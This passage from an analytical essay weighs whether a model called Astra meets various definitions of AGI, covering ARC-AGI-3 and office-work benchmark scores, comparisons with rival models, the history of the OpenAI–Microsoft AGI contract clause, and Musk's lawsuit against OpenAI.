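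More elaborate harnesses complicate this. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) says that Nvidia reported a score of 100% on all 25 public games for its own system in August, before Astra came out. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims to have reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, a model with an official score of 30.16%. That claim is unverified, and developers can study the public games before their systems play them. But anyone who thinks 99.9% makes Astra an AGI should say the same of these systems or explain the difference.

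The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing models, while the 99.9% score is better for judging whether the system people actually use can learn a new game as efficiently as a person. Astra lost more than a third of its points when it had to rely on its own notes. That is also useful to know, because a worker who returns to a project after a month away depends on good notes too, and no present-day harness can preserve every thought for that long.

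### Why a full score is not proof

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a nearly perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't claim that the model is AGI, because the games have a narrow format and fixed rules and goals. Unlike in running a school or starting a business, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is a definite way to win.

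This follows from ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to be able to learn *any* skill that a human can. Failing a simple game is strong evidence against AGI because it shows that the system can't learn something people can, while passing removes only that piece of evidence. ARC Prize designs its tests to find such skills, and describes its purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

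ARC Prize is already planning a harder test now that a machine has passed this one. It seems unfair to attribute this to the AI effect, because ARC Prize stated the limit before Astra existed. That charge may be more justified for the next test. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems. Few people could do either, so a machine that failed would not necessarily be less capable than an ordinary person.

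Counting actions also leaves out part of Chollet's definition, because it measures how much experience a player needs inside the game but not how much the player had before. ARC Prize limits the advantage of prior knowledge by using only basic concepts that it expects everyone to have. Even so, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games, and the model would then need fewer actions because of that practice. OpenAI's assurance about the settings covers the harness, not the training data. To rule out the effect of practice, a tester could try Astra on new tasks that are nothing like a grid game, such as learning an invented language from a speaker.

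### Astra and the Charter's wording

Brockman's claim is harder to defend under OpenAI's own Charter, which asks for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI published three results for Astra that bear on office work:

| Test | What it measures | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best competitor in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline part) | Operating a computer and its programs | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
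| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows with several steps, across applications | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Business Standard says that tasks like these, unlike a single question, require a model to pursue a goal through many decisions and corrections. They are therefore relevant to whether a model is "highly autonomous". OpenAI also says that Astra fills routine gaps in its instructions, asks about the important ones, and waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. A good employee does the same, so stopping to ask does not show that a system lacks autonomy.

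The AutomationBench score more than doubled from Sol to Astra, but it is still below 50%. Someone who delegated such workflows to Astra would have to find and fix the ones that had gone wrong. The OSWorld score includes credit for partly finished tasks, so a model could score 72.6% by completing about 73 tasks in 100, or by getting about 73% of the way through every task and finishing none.

OpenAI gives no human score beside any of the three scores, so they show that Astra outperforms Sol but not that it "outperforms humans". The OSWorld timing is also a comparison with Sol, which took 75 minutes for a task that took Astra roughly 40.

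OpenAI had tested earlier models on GDPval, which compares models with professionals, but it reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). Live Science says that Astra ranked significantly lower than Sol had in a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A lower rank can partly reflect better competitors, but Astra also did worse on the company's tests of customer support and scientific programming. Astra scored about 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, almost the same as Sol.

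Showing that a system can do "most economically valuable work" is even harder. The Remote Labor Index has no published score for Astra. If physical work counts, Astra is less likely to meet the criterion. It scored 29.8% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

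By November, newer models had outscored Astra on the same kinds of work. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the computer test, compared with 79.5% for Astra. Fable 5.2 also reached 64.9% on RoboDojo. If Astra's office work was enough to make it AGI, these models are AGI too. Both also meet the stricter criterion of scoring above half on AutomationBench, though neither score shows that the model could hold a job.

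### The evidence under each criterion

Astra has a stronger claim under the criterion in Chen and colleagues' Nature article, which requires enough breadth and depth. OpenAI reports 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems.

Astra also contributed to new mathematics. For more than a decade, 246 was the smallest number for which mathematicians could prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most that far apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Chen and colleagues had already accepted weaker models as generally intelligent, so they would have little reason to exclude Astra.

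The ten-part ability score would be more demanding because of its memory tests. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and can search earlier conversation for details it didn't write down. This should help with long projects, but the memory tests rule out most such aids.

| Criterion | Evidence available for Astra | Evidence missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
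| Recognition on sight | Brockman's and Huang's impressions | Any way to settle a disagreement | Depends on the observer |
| Imitation (Turing test) | Earlier models' results in short games | Long games with Astra itself | Open |
| Work (the Charter) | Three office-work scores from OpenAI | Comparison with professionals; whole jobs; physical work | Not shown |
| Breadth and depth (the Nature article) | Very high science and mathematics scores; varied office tasks | An agreed meaning of "enough" | Yes |
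| Ten-part ability score | High scores in some of the domains | Scores in all ten, above all for long-term memory | Not shown |
| Efficiency in learning (ARC Prize) | 62.7% and 99.9% on unfamiliar games | Open-ended tasks outside games | Met for these games, not for "any skill" |

The two "not shown" entries mean that evidence is missing, not that Astra fails those criteria. Running GDPval or the ten-part tests on Astra could provide much of that evidence. The "yes" is less decisive than it looks, because more evidence that a model meets the Nature article's criterion won't persuade people who reject the criterion.

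### Who gains from a verdict

Nvidia sells chips, so Huang benefits if customers believe that AGI has arrived and that they need more computing power to run it. OpenAI benefits if businesses and investors believe it got there first. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that Brockman had nothing to lose by using it. ARC Prize has the opposite interest, because fewer people would need its next test if everyone agreed that AGI was here. These interests don't make anyone's claim false, but they are a reason to judge each claim by its criterion and evidence rather than by who made it.

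For several years, a great deal of money also depended on the answer. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early backer, gave AGI a contractual meaning, which Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, has traced:

| Date | What the companies agreed or announced |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI will license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner |
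| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | OpenAI reaches AGI when its systems can generate about $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress |

The original clause excluded AGI from Microsoft's commercial rights, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible.

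The October 2025 agreement reduced the consequences of OpenAI reaching AGI. Microsoft (2025) explained that its rights to models and products would now last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. But verification by the panel would still have ended OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030. Because the decision still had these consequences, it made sense to let outsiders make it.

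That arrangement lasted six months. Under the amendment Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total limit. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. Brockman confirmed this at the Astra launch by saying the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

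He could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting any payment. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI six months earlier, a panel of experts would have had to examine the claim under the contract's definition. As it was, nobody outside the company had to rule on it.

### Why profit is a poor measure of capacity to work

The reported $100 billion threshold was the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, according to the documents that Willison cites. It is reasonable for a contract to protect investors until they can collect their full return, but this threshold makes "AGI" depend on the terms of an investment. If the investors had negotiated half the return, the threshold would have been about $50 billion, and a machine could have qualified as AGI sooner without being any more capable.

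Profit also depends on competition. Suppose a system costs $200 billion a year to run and can do work for which employers now pay people $1 trillion a year. A company with the only such system might charge $600 billion a year, make $400 billion in profit, and pass the $100 billion threshold in three months. If five companies had equally good systems, they might undercut one another until the price was barely above $200 billion. Perhaps none of them would ever reach $100 billion in profit, although all five systems could do the same work.

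The measure could also count a narrow system as general, since a single narrow product such as a search engine can earn enormous profits. The reported wording referred to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so the two companies could still have disagreed about how much a system would earn.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, claimed in a lawsuit that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. If so, the original exclusion meant that OpenAI should not have licensed it to Microsoft. The claim therefore put OpenAI at legal risk, even though it would have been excellent publicity for GPT-4.

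Musk first sued in March 2024 and took the case to a federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). His complaint centred on $38 million he had given OpenAI, which he said was meant to support AI research for the benefit of humanity. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

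No court decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended before the jurors could weigh its merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though Fortune (2026) reports that the judge saw substantial evidence for the jury's finding. Even a verdict on the merits might have left the question open, because the jury could have decided whether OpenAI misused a donation without deciding how intelligent GPT-4 was.
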